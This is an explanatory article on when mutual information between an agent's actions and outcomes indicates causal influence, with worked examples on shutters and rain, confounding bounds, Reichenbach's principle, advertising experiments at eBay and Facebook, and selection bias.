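# When mutual information between actions and outcomes indicates causal influence, and when it does not

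## Mutual information, interventions and an example

In information theory, mutual information measures how strongly two uncertain quantities are associated. Researchers who study agents (animals, robots, programs, or anything else that chooses actions) can compute it between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards. A high value can arise because the agent controls the outcome, but it can also arise for other reasons. If the lights in a house go on and off in step with a switch, the switch probably controls them, whereas people carry umbrellas on wet days without causing the rain. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, remark that applied work often mistakes this kind of dependence for causation. Zero mutual information doesn't rule out control either, because an agent can decide whether an outcome happens while its actions carry no information about that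 outcome.

Telling these cases apart takes a way to measure dependence and a separate definition of influence.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity O that takes the value o with probability P(o), the entropy is

H(O) = −Σ P(o) log₂ P(o),

where the sum runs over all the values O can take. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, give the number a concrete reading. Somebody who knows the probabilities tries to find the value of O by asking yes/no questions, splitting the remaining probability as nearly in half as possible each time. On average this takes between H(O) and H(O) + 1 questions.

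Now let the guesser see the agent's action, A, before asking anything. Some uncertainty about O usually remains, and the conditional entropy H(O|A) is its average over the actions, with more weight on the actions that occur more often. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A).

It is the average number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. An equivalent formula compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability the pair would have if A and O were unrelated:

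I(A;O) = Σ P(a,o) log₂ [ P(a,o) / (P(a)P(o)) ].

When A and O are independent, every ratio in the sum is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. The total is 0 only when A and O are independent. Covariance, by contrast, can be 0 even when two quantities have a strong but curved relationship. "Dependence" here means any departure from independence, whatever produced it.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;O) equals I(O;A). But influence can run in only one direction, as when the switch controls the lamp. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show the direction of an influence, even where one exists.

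Sometimes a third quantity S matters as well, such as the situation in which the agent acts. Conditional mutual information,

I(A;O|S) = H(O|S) − H(O|A,S),

is the mutual information that remains between A and O once S is known, averaged over the values of S. It can be smaller than I(A;O), and it can also be larger. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, discuss a person who bets on the toss of a fair coin. Suppose this person bets heads half the time. Let A be the bet, O whether the person wins, and S how the coin lands. The chance of winning is one half whichever way the bet goes, so I(A;O) = 0. For an observer who knows how the coin landed, though, the bet settles the matter, and I(A;O|S) = 1 bit.

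### Seeing an action and setting it

Nothing so far involves causes, and further calculation with the same probabilities would not introduce them. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, separates concepts that one can define from the joint distribution of the observed variables, such as correlation and dependence, from those that one cannot, such as influence and confounding. The joint distribution is the table of how often each combination of values occurs. A complete table of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether getting rid of the symptom would cure the disease. Even unlimited data would not settle this, because the table describes the world as it runs now and the question is about what would happen if somebody interfered. Answering it requires some assumption about mechanisms.

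The usual way to write down such assumptions is a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it may directly influence. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and X gets its value from its parents and from chance, by a mechanism of its own. Pearl points out that the assumptions lie mainly in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be weak or nil. If the chance element in each mechanism is independent of the others, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its parents.

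A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome. Heckerman and Shachter use an old example, a gene that causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. If the gene were the only link between smoking and lung cancer, smokers would get lung cancer more often than other people, but taking up smoking would not raise a person's risk.

An intervention, written do(A=a), sets A to the value a regardless of A's usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference between intervention and observation with a barometer. One person reports seeing the barometer at reading x, and another reports setting it to x. Ordinary conditional probability would treat the two reports alike because it can only condition on the event "the barometer reads x", but only the first report helps predict a storm.

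The intervention do(A=a) removes every arrow into A from the graph. In the product, it deletes the factor for A and sets A to a in the other factors. The result is P(o|do(a)), the probability of the outcome when somebody sets the action, whereas P(o|a) is its probability when somebody only observes the action. A influences O if setting A to different values would change the probabilities of O.

That definition concerns probabilities, not single cases. Under it, the bet does not influence winning because the odds are even either way, although on any given toss the other bet would have reversed the result. Heckerman and Shachter instead ask whether the outcome itself would be the same whatever the person decided, so under their definition the bet is a cause of winning. Either definition is workable, but the probabilistic one better suits mutual information, which is calculated from probabilities.

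A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. In the graph, it is the mechanism for A. In the formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the model fixes the probabilities of everything except the agent's decisions, and the policy supplies the missing factors. An intervention on the action overrides the policy and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

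### The shutters

Take a room with one unglazed window and a pair of shutters. Whether it rains, R, is a fair coin. An agent opens or closes the shutters, A. The room stays dry, D, unless it rains with the shutters open. The graph has arrows from R to D and from A to D, plus an arrow from R to A if the agent takes the weather into account. The joint probability is

P(r,a,d) = P(r) · P(a|r) · P(d|r,a),

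and the middle factor is the policy.

What the shutters influence does not depend on that factor, because an intervention deletes it. Forcing the shutters open leaves the chance of rain at one half, and so does forcing them shut, so the shutters do not influence rain. The chance of a wet room, on the other hand, is

P(wet|do(open)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½,

P(wet|do(closed)) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0,

so the shutters do influence whether the room stays dry. Any sign of influence worth trusting should come out negative for rain and positive for dryness.

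Now consider two agents. One foresees the weather perfectly and closes the shutters exactly when it is going to rain; call this the forecast policy. The other tosses a fair coin of its own and closes the shutters on heads, which is the coin policy. The four possible kinds of day then have these probabilities:

| Weather | Shutters | Room | Forecast policy | Coin policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Open | Wet | 0 | ¼ |
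| Rain | Closed | Dry | ½ | ¼ |
| No rain | Open | Dry | ½ | ¼ |
| No rain | Closed | Dry | 0 | ¼ |

Start with the forecast policy. Rain is a fair coin, so H(R) = 1 bit. Anyone who sees the shutters knows the weather for certain, so H(R|A) = 0, and

I(A;R) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

This is as large as mutual information with a fair coin can be, and the shutters have no influence on rain whatever. The room, meanwhile, is dry every day. There is no uncertainty about it for the shutters to reduce, so H(D) = 0 and

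I(A;D) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Mutual information is therefore at its maximum for the outcome the agent cannot affect and zero for the one it can. The agent's action keeps the room dry each time it rains, so reliably that the state of the room is statistically independent of the action. The graph does not imply that A and D are independent, so the example violates faithfulness, the common assumption that variables are never independent merely because effects cancel out.

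Under the coin policy the shutters are no guide to the weather. H(R) and H(R|A) are both 1 bit, and I(A;R) = 0. The room is wet on one day in four, so

H(D) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits.

With the shutters closed the room is certainly dry and no uncertainty remains. With the shutters open it is wet half the time, which leaves 1 bit. Each happens on half the days:

H(D|A) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.50 bits,

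I(A;D) ≈ 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

The mutual information is now zero for rain and positive for dryness, as it should be. The pair-by-pair formula gives the same answer for dryness. The open-and-wet days contribute ¼ log₂ 2 = 0.25, the open-and-dry days ¼ log₂ ⅔ ≈ −0.15, and the closed-and-dry days ½ log₂ 4⁄3 ≈ 0.21, for a total of 0.31.

The figure of 0.31 bits depends on how often the agent opens the shutters, as well as on the shutters themselves. If the agent's coin opened them only one day in ten, it would have the same window and the same power over the room, but I(A;D) would be about 0.19 bits.

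A comparison of seeing with setting shows where the forecast policy goes wrong:

| Probability of | Seen, forecast policy | Seen, coin policy | Set from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, shutters open | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Rain, shutters closed | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Wet room, shutters open | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Wet room, shutters closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the coin policy, observing the shutters in a given position and setting them there give the same result in every row, but under the forecast policy they do so only in the last row.

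For the forecast policy, conditioning on the weather still gives zero mutual information, I(A;D|R) = 0, because the weather determines the action and leaves no variation in it to compare. Conditioning works well for the coin policy. On rainy days the shutters determine the state of the room (1 bit), on other days they make no difference (0 bits), and the average is half a bit.

Applying a different formula to the same observations would not solve the problem. Suppose a sheet of glass sits behind the shutters, so that the room stays dry whether they are open or shut. Under the forecast policy, this room produces the same table as the unglazed one: half the days are rainy, shut and dry, and the other half are rainless, open and dry. No amount of record-keeping under this policy would tell an observer which room it was, even though the shutters keep rain out of only the unglazed room. The observer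 would need to see a rainy day with the shutters open. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) note in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that a causal model has to specify what its mechanisms would do with combinations of inputs that never occur, and that nobody can learn this from passive observation, even with the correct graph. Ay and Polani test information flow, the causal measure they propose, on a similar pair of systems, which look identical to an observer but respond differently to intervention.

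Acting without regard to the weather is not quite enough for I(A;D) to reveal the agent's influence, because the action must also vary. If the agent keeps the shutters closed every day, I(A;D) is zero again. Nor is it enough for the action to vary in every kind of weather if it still depends on the weather. Suppose the agent closes the shutters whenever a forecast predicts rain, and the forecast is right nine times in ten, whether or not it rains. The agent will then sometimes leave the shutters open in the rain, and I(A;D) rises to about 0.05 bits. But I(A;R) is about 0.53 bits, ten times as much, even though the agent does not influence the rain at all.

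These agents all have the same window and weather, and differ only in the rule they use to choose an action. Which rules make mutual information a good sign of influence, and which make it a bad one?

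## Why dependence on an action is evidence of influence

Mutual information between actions and outcomes is good evidence of influence when the agent's policy rules out every other source of the dependence. Checking whether a policy does this requires a list of the other possible sources. The usual list starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Where dependence comes from

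If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, most people would check the fuse rather than assume that two bulbs burned out together by chance. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes this example from Reichenbach, who concluded from such cases that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. When a common cause is responsible, the two events are independent among the cases where it is present and among the cases where it is absent. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause "screens off" one event from the other.

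The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on another of Reichenbach's examples, a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, and one night in ten the food is bad. On those nights each actor falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Their illnesses therefore have about 0.06 bits of mutual information, although neither actor makes the other ill.

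For an action A and an outcome O, the principle allows three explanations of a dependence: A causes O, O causes A, or something else causes both. The dependence can also come from the way somebody selected the cases. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) supposes that anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with the same blood pressure, the two will be negatively correlated, because someone with high blood pressure and a low weight is more likely to be anxious.

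The list follows from the assumptions behind causal graphs. If the chance elements in the mechanisms are independent of one another, two variables can be dependent only if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other or from a third variable to both, unless somebody has selected cases by a common effect. Assuming that the chance elements are independent is much like assuming Reichenbach's principle itself, so this isn't an independent proof of it. Measurements on entangled quantum particles are an exception to the principle, because they show correlations that no common cause can screen off in the way Reichenbach required, though Papineau points out that these correlations appear only under very carefully controlled conditions. Two series that both drift upwards over time can also look related when they are not.

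A more practical exception for anyone studying agents arises when the action and outcome overlap, since the argument requires them to be distinct. If a dart lands in a small region of a board, it also lands in any larger region that contains it, but neither landing causes the other. Similarly, if the action is how a robot bends its elbow and the outcome is the robot's posture, the two are dependent by definition.

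Three precautions deal with the rival explanations:

- **Time order.** Causes do not come after their effects, so an outcome that comes after the action cannot have caused it. What counts is when the world settles the outcome, not when somebody finds out. A card lying face down already has its value, and a bet on it comes too late to change that. Heckerman and Shachter use a related test: if anyone could in principle have observed a variable before the decision, the decision does not affect it.
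- **Randomisation.** If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, and the coin has no connection with the outcome except through the action, then the action and the outcome have no common cause.
- **Complete records.** An observer who keeps every case, however it turned out, has not selected any.

When an action is randomised, influence is the only explanation left for a dependence between the action and a later outcome. Time order rules out the outcome causing the action, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, someone who closes the shutters this evening because they expect rain tomorrow is acting on clouds or a forecast, and the weather that produced those also produces the rain. Only randomisation removes this common cause.

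### When the action is random

Randomisation also gives an exact result. Let C stand for all the common causes of A and O taken together. The probability of an outcome after seeing an action, and its probability after setting the action, are

P(o|a) = Σ P(c|a) P(o|a,c),

P(o|do(a)) = Σ P(c) P(o|a,c),

where both sums run over the values of C. They differ only in the weights. Seeing the action changes what an observer should believe about C, whereas setting it leaves C as it was. If the agent randomises the action, then P(c|a) = P(c), and the two lines are equal.

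Mutual information is therefore a comparison between the results of interventions:

I(A;O) = Σ P(a) Σ P(o|do(a)) log₂ [ P(o|do(a)) / P(o) ].

I(A;O) is zero only if every action the agent sometimes takes leads to the same probabilities for O. So if the agent gives every available action some chance, I(A;O) is positive exactly when A influences O. This is why I(A;O) correctly indicated whether there was influence in both the rain and room examples under the coin policy.

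The same argument works within each situation S if the agent observes S and then chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on S and on nothing else that affects the outcome. If the policy also has full support, meaning that it gives every available action a nonzero probability in every situation, I(A;O|S) is positive exactly when the action changes the probabilities of O in at least one situation that occurs.

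This requires the observer to have recorded S. An example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) shows what can happen otherwise. A player shoots at goal only when healthy and close to it, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach can see where the player is but not whether the player is healthy, and finds that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders a shot from there whether or not the player is healthy, the chance of a goal is only one quarter, because half the time the player is unfit and will miss.

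The player does not make this mistake, because the player knows their own health. Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent learning from its own actions can treat the frequencies it observes as causal, since it knows what its choices depend on. That is reasonable for a program whose inputs and random numbers are all recorded. It is less safe for people, who often don't know what moved them to act. Even the player in the example learns only what happens when they shoot. A player who always shoots when healthy and close has no cases of not shooting to compare with, just as the agent with the forecast policy had no cases of leaving the shutters open in the rain.

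### When nobody randomised

Most records of behaviour come from agents that were not tossing coins. A dependence in such records can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

odds of influence after seeing a dependence = odds before × P(dependence | influence) / P(dependence | no influence).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability that actions and outcomes are dependent if the action has influence. This is usually close to 1, because an action's effects rarely cancel exactly, so influence normally produces some dependence. Most of the variation between subjects is in the denominator, which is the probability of dependence if the action has no influence.

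Suppose that the action influences the outcome in 10% of action–outcome pairs, and that 90% of those pairs show a dependence. If 5% of the remaining pairs also show one, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, and finding a dependence raises the probability of influence from 10% to 67%. If 60% of the remaining pairs show one, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%.

A rat pressing a lever in a plain box is probably closer to the 5% case, since few things could affect both the rat's paws and the food dispenser. Surveys of diet and health are closer to the 60% case, because income, age and education affect almost everything they measure. Researchers disagree about whether a good choice of measured variables can deal with hidden common causes. Papineau reports that epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think it often can, enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only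 randomised trials, and econometricians mostly fall somewhere in between.

### How much dependence a common cause can produce

So far the evidence has been only that a dependence exists. Its size matters too, because a weak common cause cannot produce a strong dependence. There are two ways to split up the information that A carries about C and O together, and they must give the same total:

I(A;O) + I(A;C|O) = I(A;C) + I(A;O|C).

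If the common cause C is the only link between the action and the outcome, they are independent given C, and the last term is zero. The second term cannot be negative, so I(A;O) ≤ I(A;C). Swapping A and O gives I(A;O) ≤ I(C;O). Neither limit can be larger than H(C), the entropy of the common cause. In the theatre troupe, the actors' illnesses share 0.06 bits with each other, each illness shares about 0.16 bits with the state of the food, and the state of the food has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

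Suppose a panel has eight buttons and a lamp with eight colours. Someone presses the buttons equally often, following an unrecorded rule. Each button has its own colour, which appears nine times in ten when that button is pressed. Otherwise, one of the other seven colours appears at random. The lamp's colour has 3 bits of entropy, of which about 0.75 remain once the button is known, so I(A;O) ≈ 2.25 bits. Suppose also that the only plausible common cause is whether it is day or night. With two values, it has at most 1 bit of entropy and could account for at most 1 of the 2.25 bits, so the buttons must influence the lamp. A common cause with eight or more values could account for all 2.25 bits, in which case the size of the dependence would not show whether the buttons influence the lamp.

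Geiger, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *Estimating Causal Effects by Bounding Confounding*, allow influence and a common cause to operate together. Their starting point is

I(A;O|C) ≥ I(A;O) − I(A;C),

which follows from the equation above. When the left-hand side is positive, the action makes a difference in some states of the common cause, though the differences could still average out, as they did with the bet on a coin. Another of their theorems deals with that possibility. It concerns the average distance, in bits, between the probabilities an observer sees after each action and those that would follow if somebody set the action. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) This average is never more than I(A;C). But if A had no influence, the average would be at least I(A;O). So whenever I(A;O) is larger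 than I(A;C), the action influences the outcome.

In one example, patients take a drug on different dates, and each recovers on the day they take it. Nobody assigned the dates at random. A common cause such as wealth might affect both a patient's treatment and the speed of recovery, but to produce this pattern if the drug had no effect, it would have to determine the exact day each patient took the drug. If no common cause does that, the drug has some effect.

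In a second example, a mail-order company has sent advertising letters to about half the people on its register, so the entropy of whether a person was sent a letter is H(A) ≈ 1 bit. Its guidelines told staff to write to likely buyers, which makes the customer's character a common cause of getting a letter and placing an order. Only about half the letters went out according to the guidelines. Geiger and colleagues show that the mutual information between the customer's character and the sending of letters is then at most 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 bits. If the mutual information between letters and orders is 0.75 bits, at least 0.25 bits must come from the letters' effect on orders.

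The calculation assumes that the other half of the staff chose recipients without regard to anything that affects orders. If they ignored the guidelines because they had their own ideas about who would buy, the limit of 0.5 bits no longer holds.

The bound can also be negative when an action does influence the outcome, so a negative result is not evidence against influence. For the agent whose forecast was right nine times in ten, the subtraction gives 0.05 − 0.53 = −0.48, even though the shutters did keep the room dry.

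Similar bounds exist for more complicated graphs. In *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014) use the fact that the entropies of independent variables add up to turn a causal graph with hidden variables into a set of linear constraints on entropies. A standard algorithm can then derive what those constraints imply for the measured variables. The resulting inequalities are simple but incomplete, because some data satisfy all of them and still could not have come from the graph.

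### Looking for a third variable

All of these bounds require a limit on the strength of the common cause, and often no such limit is known. Vivek Hebbar's forum post *A simple rule for causation* (2026) proposes using other variables to test whether A causes B when the two are known to be dependent. If any variable is related to A but independent of B, then A does not cause B. If a long search finds only variables related to both, that is moderate evidence that A causes B. The evidence is stronger when the search has been wide and most variables in the system have many causes.

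Laziness makes people less likely to carry an umbrella but has nothing to do with the weather, so carrying umbrellas does not cause rain. In the other direction, it is hard to think of anything related to rain that is unrelated to carrying an umbrella.

The test works because most things have some causes of their own. If A causes B, anything that affects A also affects B through A, and will normally be related to both. If A and B only share a common cause, A's other causes don't affect B, and a search should eventually find one that is related to A alone. No pattern of dependence among three variables can rule out that A and B have only a common cause. But finding a single variable related to A and not to B can rule out that A causes B, so the method is to search hard for one.

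Papineau gives a more formal version, inspired by the philosopher Daniel Hausman's 1998 work. In this version, A causes B if and only if A and B are correlated, everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. The last condition determines the direction of causation. To prove the equivalence, Papineau assumes faithfulness and that every quantity has some source of variation independent of its other causes. Papineau does not accept the result as a definition of causation, because faithfulness can fail.

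Hebbar's post lists two exceptions that match those assumptions. One is control systems such as thermostats, which people design so that effects cancel. The other is when every measurable cause of A is also a cause of B. The forecast policy is an example of the second, because only the rain moves the shutters. Under the coin policy, the agent's coin is the variable the test requires. It is related to the position of the shutters and unrelated to rain, so the shutters do not cause rain. It is also related to whether the room stays dry, as it should be if the shutters keep the rain out. Randomising an action provides the independent cause that an observer would otherwise have to find.

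### Are actions special?

Some philosophers explain causation itself in terms of action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The relevant probabilities are those that apply when A begins with the agent's free act. If someone freely chose how to set a barometer's dial, for instance, its reading would no longer be correlated with storms.

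The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents an objection. An experimenter might look at the atmospheric pressure and freely decide to set a barometer's dial to match. The dial would still correlate with storms without influencing them. Even choosing an action independently of the outcome's other causes may not be enough. Giving patients a drug can help them through a placebo effect even though the substance does nothing. Giving the drug then influences recovery, but swallowing the substance does not, so an observer who records swallowing it as "the action" will wrongly credit the substance with the placebo effect.

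James Woodward's account replaces free action with intervention. An intervention must override A's usual causes and affect the outcome only through A. It must not share a cause with the outcome that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. These conditions don't mention people or freedom, and a natural event could meet them all. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that the two accounts are closer than Woodward thinks, and grants that the 1993 version of the agency theory lacked some elements that Woodward rightly stresses. Price now sees the agency theory as explaining why creatures that act come to think in terms of causes, which leaves the question of evidence to conditions like Woodward's.

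*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward 2007) argues that many voluntary actions do meet those conditions, and conjectures that people and some other animals treat their own actions as interventions by default. When a child bangs a spoon on a table, whatever prompted the bang probably could not have caused the noise in any other way. Actions are a favourable case for inferring influence because an action and what follows it are less likely to share a cause than two events picked at random.

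But real choices have causes. Papineau sees no special kind of connection between actions and results. If an action is independent of the other causes of a result, its apparent effect is its real effect. If the action tends to occur with other causes that favour the result, its apparent effect is too large, and if it tends to occur with causes that work against the result, its apparent effect is too small. Competent agents are the most likely to act in ways that correlate with these other causes. For example, a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients, and the agent at the window closes the shutters because it is going to rain.

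## Dependence without influence

### Acting on a sign

People who see the doctor often are ill more often than other people, but staying away from doctors would not make anyone healthier. Schulte and Poupart borrow this example from Pearl. If the doctor can do nothing about the infection, the graph is

visit ← symptoms ← infection → days in bed,

with no arrow from the visit to the days in bed. Someone who notices symptoms early will see the doctor before the worst days come. The visit then carries information about those days, and comes before them, without affecting them.

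When an agent acts on a sign of an outcome it cannot change, its actions carry more information about that outcome the more reliable the sign is. Suppose the outcome happens half the time, and the agent acts exactly when the sign points to it. If the sign is right with probability q, whether or not the outcome is coming, then I(A;O) = 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This gives 0.03 bits for a sign that is right 60% of the time, 0.53 bits at 90%, as with the shutters and the forecast, and 0.92 bits at 99%.

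The remedy is to record the sign. If the agent responds to nothing else that is related to the outcome, then I(A;O|sign) = 0, and the observer doesn't need to measure the infection. But often the observer doesn't have the sign. Schulte and Poupart mention a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings include the speeds and positions of the other cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver was watching. Since people brake when they see danger ahead, braking can look more dangerous in the recordings than it is.

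Conditioning on the sign can also hide real influence. Suppose a signal is on half the time, and 99 times in 100 someone obeys it, pressing a button when it is on and leaving the button alone when it is off. A lamp lights exactly when the button is down. The button controls the lamp completely, and I(A;O) = 1 bit. But the signal alone predicts the lamp almost perfectly, so I(A;O|signal) is only 0.08 bits. Janzing and colleagues point to the limiting case, in which the action always copies the other variable and the conditional mutual information is zero, as it was for the shutters under the forecast policy.

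Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much information the whole policy of a successful agent carries about its world. Their world has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. Every action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent collects a reward that depends on the state, and at least two states give different rewards. An observer who knows none of the probabilities treats every possible set of them as equally likely, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. That policy carries exactly

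I(world; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits.

The proof counts the worlds in which each policy is best. A policy here picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies, and in almost every world exactly one of them is best. If policy p is best in some world, then swapping the effects of the two actions wherever p and another policy q differ gives a world where q is best. This swap turns the set of worlds where p is best into an equally large set where q is best, so each policy is best in the same share of worlds, 1/mⁿ. Learning which policy is best therefore gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about the world. Harwood and colleagues prove this for rewards summed over a fixed period, for sums that discount later rewards, and for long-run averages.

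These bits do not measure the agent's control over its world. The agent did not set the probabilities that govern the world; the world shaped the policy, through whatever process found the policy. The result also holds for any starting assumption that treats the actions alike, including one under which all four actions nearly always have almost the same effects. The optimal policy would still carry 20 bits about such a world, even though the agent's choice of actions would make little difference there. To study the agent's influence, an observer has to hold the world fixed and compare actions within it.

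### A hidden common cause

In advertising, the action is showing somebody an ad and the outcome is a purchase. What links them is often something nobody has measured, namely how much the person already wanted the product:

ad ← interest → purchase.

Suppose half the visitors to a website want a product. Of these, 80% see an ad for it, because they search for it or the advertising system targets them. Only 20% of the other visitors see the ad. One in ten of the people who want the product buys it, with or without the ad, and nobody else does. Then 8% of those who saw the ad buy the product, against 2% of those who did not. I(A;O) is only about 0.015 bits, since most people in both groups buy nothing, but a seller who compared the groups would conclude that the ad quadruples sales. If the seller could record interest and compare visitors with the same interest, the difference would vanish,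 and I(A;O|interest) would be 0.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the size of this error at eBay, which was paying for ads beside web search results. In the first test, in March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo! and MSN for searches that contained its own name, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. People who would have clicked the ad clicked the unpaid link to eBay instead, and the company kept 99.5% of the traffic.

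The main experiment covered all the other searches, for which eBay managed more than 100 million keywords and combinations. For 60 days the company stopped these ads in 68 of the 210 market areas in the United States. The researchers drew candidate areas at random and then used an algorithm to match areas whose past sales had moved together, so the choice was not purely random. A common measure of an ad's success credits it with purchases made soon after a click, here within 24 hours. By that measure, sales in the areas without ads fell by more than 72%. But total sales hardly changed, and Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads added 0.66% to sales, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

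They then compared the returns estimated by different methods. Relating sales to ad spending in the ordinary records gave a return of 4,173%. Allowing for differences between areas and dates lowered the estimate to 1,632%. The experiment gave −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%), meaning each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents. These are short-term returns for a company that most shoppers already knew, and a new business might get a higher return.

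The ads brought in new users and raised purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But they had no detectable effect on frequent customers, who accounted for most of the spending and most of the sales that followed clicks.

### Measuring more about each person

If interest is the hidden cause, detailed records about each person should serve as a proxy for it. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested this with 15 randomised trials that Facebook ran in 2015. In each trial, Facebook randomly divided a campaign's target audience into a test group, who could see the ads, and a control group, who could not. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the ads.

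The researchers then ignored the control group, as if nobody had run a trial, and compared people in the test group who had seen the ads with those who had not. Heavy internet users see more ads and also do more of their shopping online, and Facebook's system aims ads at people it expects to buy. To correct for these differences, the researchers compared people with similar estimated chances of seeing the ad, based on age, sex, activity on Facebook, census data and a score that Facebook computed from many characteristics.

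They reported the results as lift, the percentage by which the ads raised purchases among the people who saw them. Five of the campaigns show how much the results varied:

| Campaign | Raw comparison | After adjustment | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 316% | 99% | 73% |
| Study 5 | 678% | 306% | 450% |
| Study 9 | 4,074% | 1,724% | 2.4% |
| Study 11 | 392% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Study 15 | 126% | −13% | 2.4% |

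Adjustment nearly recovered the right answer in study 11, but in study 9 it left an estimate about 700 times too large, and in studies 5 and 15 it turned an overestimate into an underestimate. For purchases, the estimates in half the campaigns were consistently off by more than a factor of three. Gordon and colleagues calculated that closing the gap in study 9 would require a missing variable with five to ten times the explanatory power of everything they had measured.

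Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used neural networks to match people by their chance of seeing the ad. They also tried double machine learning, a newer method that models both the chance of seeing the ad and the chance of responding. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
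|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison, but double machine learning made the estimate worse in roughly one case in five. The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Whether a person sees an ad depends on an auction held at that moment, and platforms typically do not keep its details.

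Conditioning on an extra variable can create a dependence where there was none. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who is always right tosses a coin every evening. On heads, the forecaster hangs out a red flag if rain is coming and a blue one if it is not. On tails, the colours are reversed. The flag has no influence on the weather, and it carries no information about the weather to anyone who hasn't seen the coin. An observer who records the coin can tell from the flag whether it will rain, so I(A;O|coin) = 1 bit. Controlling for everything that happened before the action is therefore not a safe rule, even for variables that, like the coin, are independent of the outcome. The observer needs to control for the common cause itself, or for something that blocks its path to the action or the outcome.

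Randomising the ads avoids the problem but has drawbacks. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) lists engineering work and lost opportunities among them, and predicts that advertisers will not run an experiment for every campaign. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) treats randomised trials as ground truth but calls them too noisy and coarse to divide the credit for a sale among many ads. Amazon therefore combines them with predictive models.

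### Cases selected by their results

Randomisation gives no protection if somebody later throws cases away because of how they turned out. Suppose two people toss fair coins in separate rooms, and a clerk writes down the results only when at least one coin shows heads. The graph is

first coin → recorded ← second coin.

The clerk's book contains heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads equally often. Each coin shows heads in two-thirds of the entries, which gives it an entropy of 0.92 bits. When the first coin shows heads, the second could still be either, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. When the first shows tails, the second must be heads. So

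H(O|A) = ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 0 ≈ 0.67 bits,

I(A;O) ≈ 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25 bits.

Rarer events make the problem worse. For example, a recorder might save each minute of data in which a robot moves or an alarm sounds, with each event happening independently in one minute out of ten. In the saved minutes, the alarm sounds 10% of the time when the robot moves and 100% of the time when it stays still. The mutual information is about 0.75 bits, and the robot's movement appears to prevent the alarm from sounding.

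The remedy is to keep the data from every minute. Once the quiet minutes have been discarded, more detail about the saved ones seldom helps. It can help if the robot triggers the recorder only through a motion sensor and the data include the sensor's reading. The robot's movement and the alarm are then independent again among minutes with the same reading, but the robot's movement varies among those minutes only if the sensor is imperfect.

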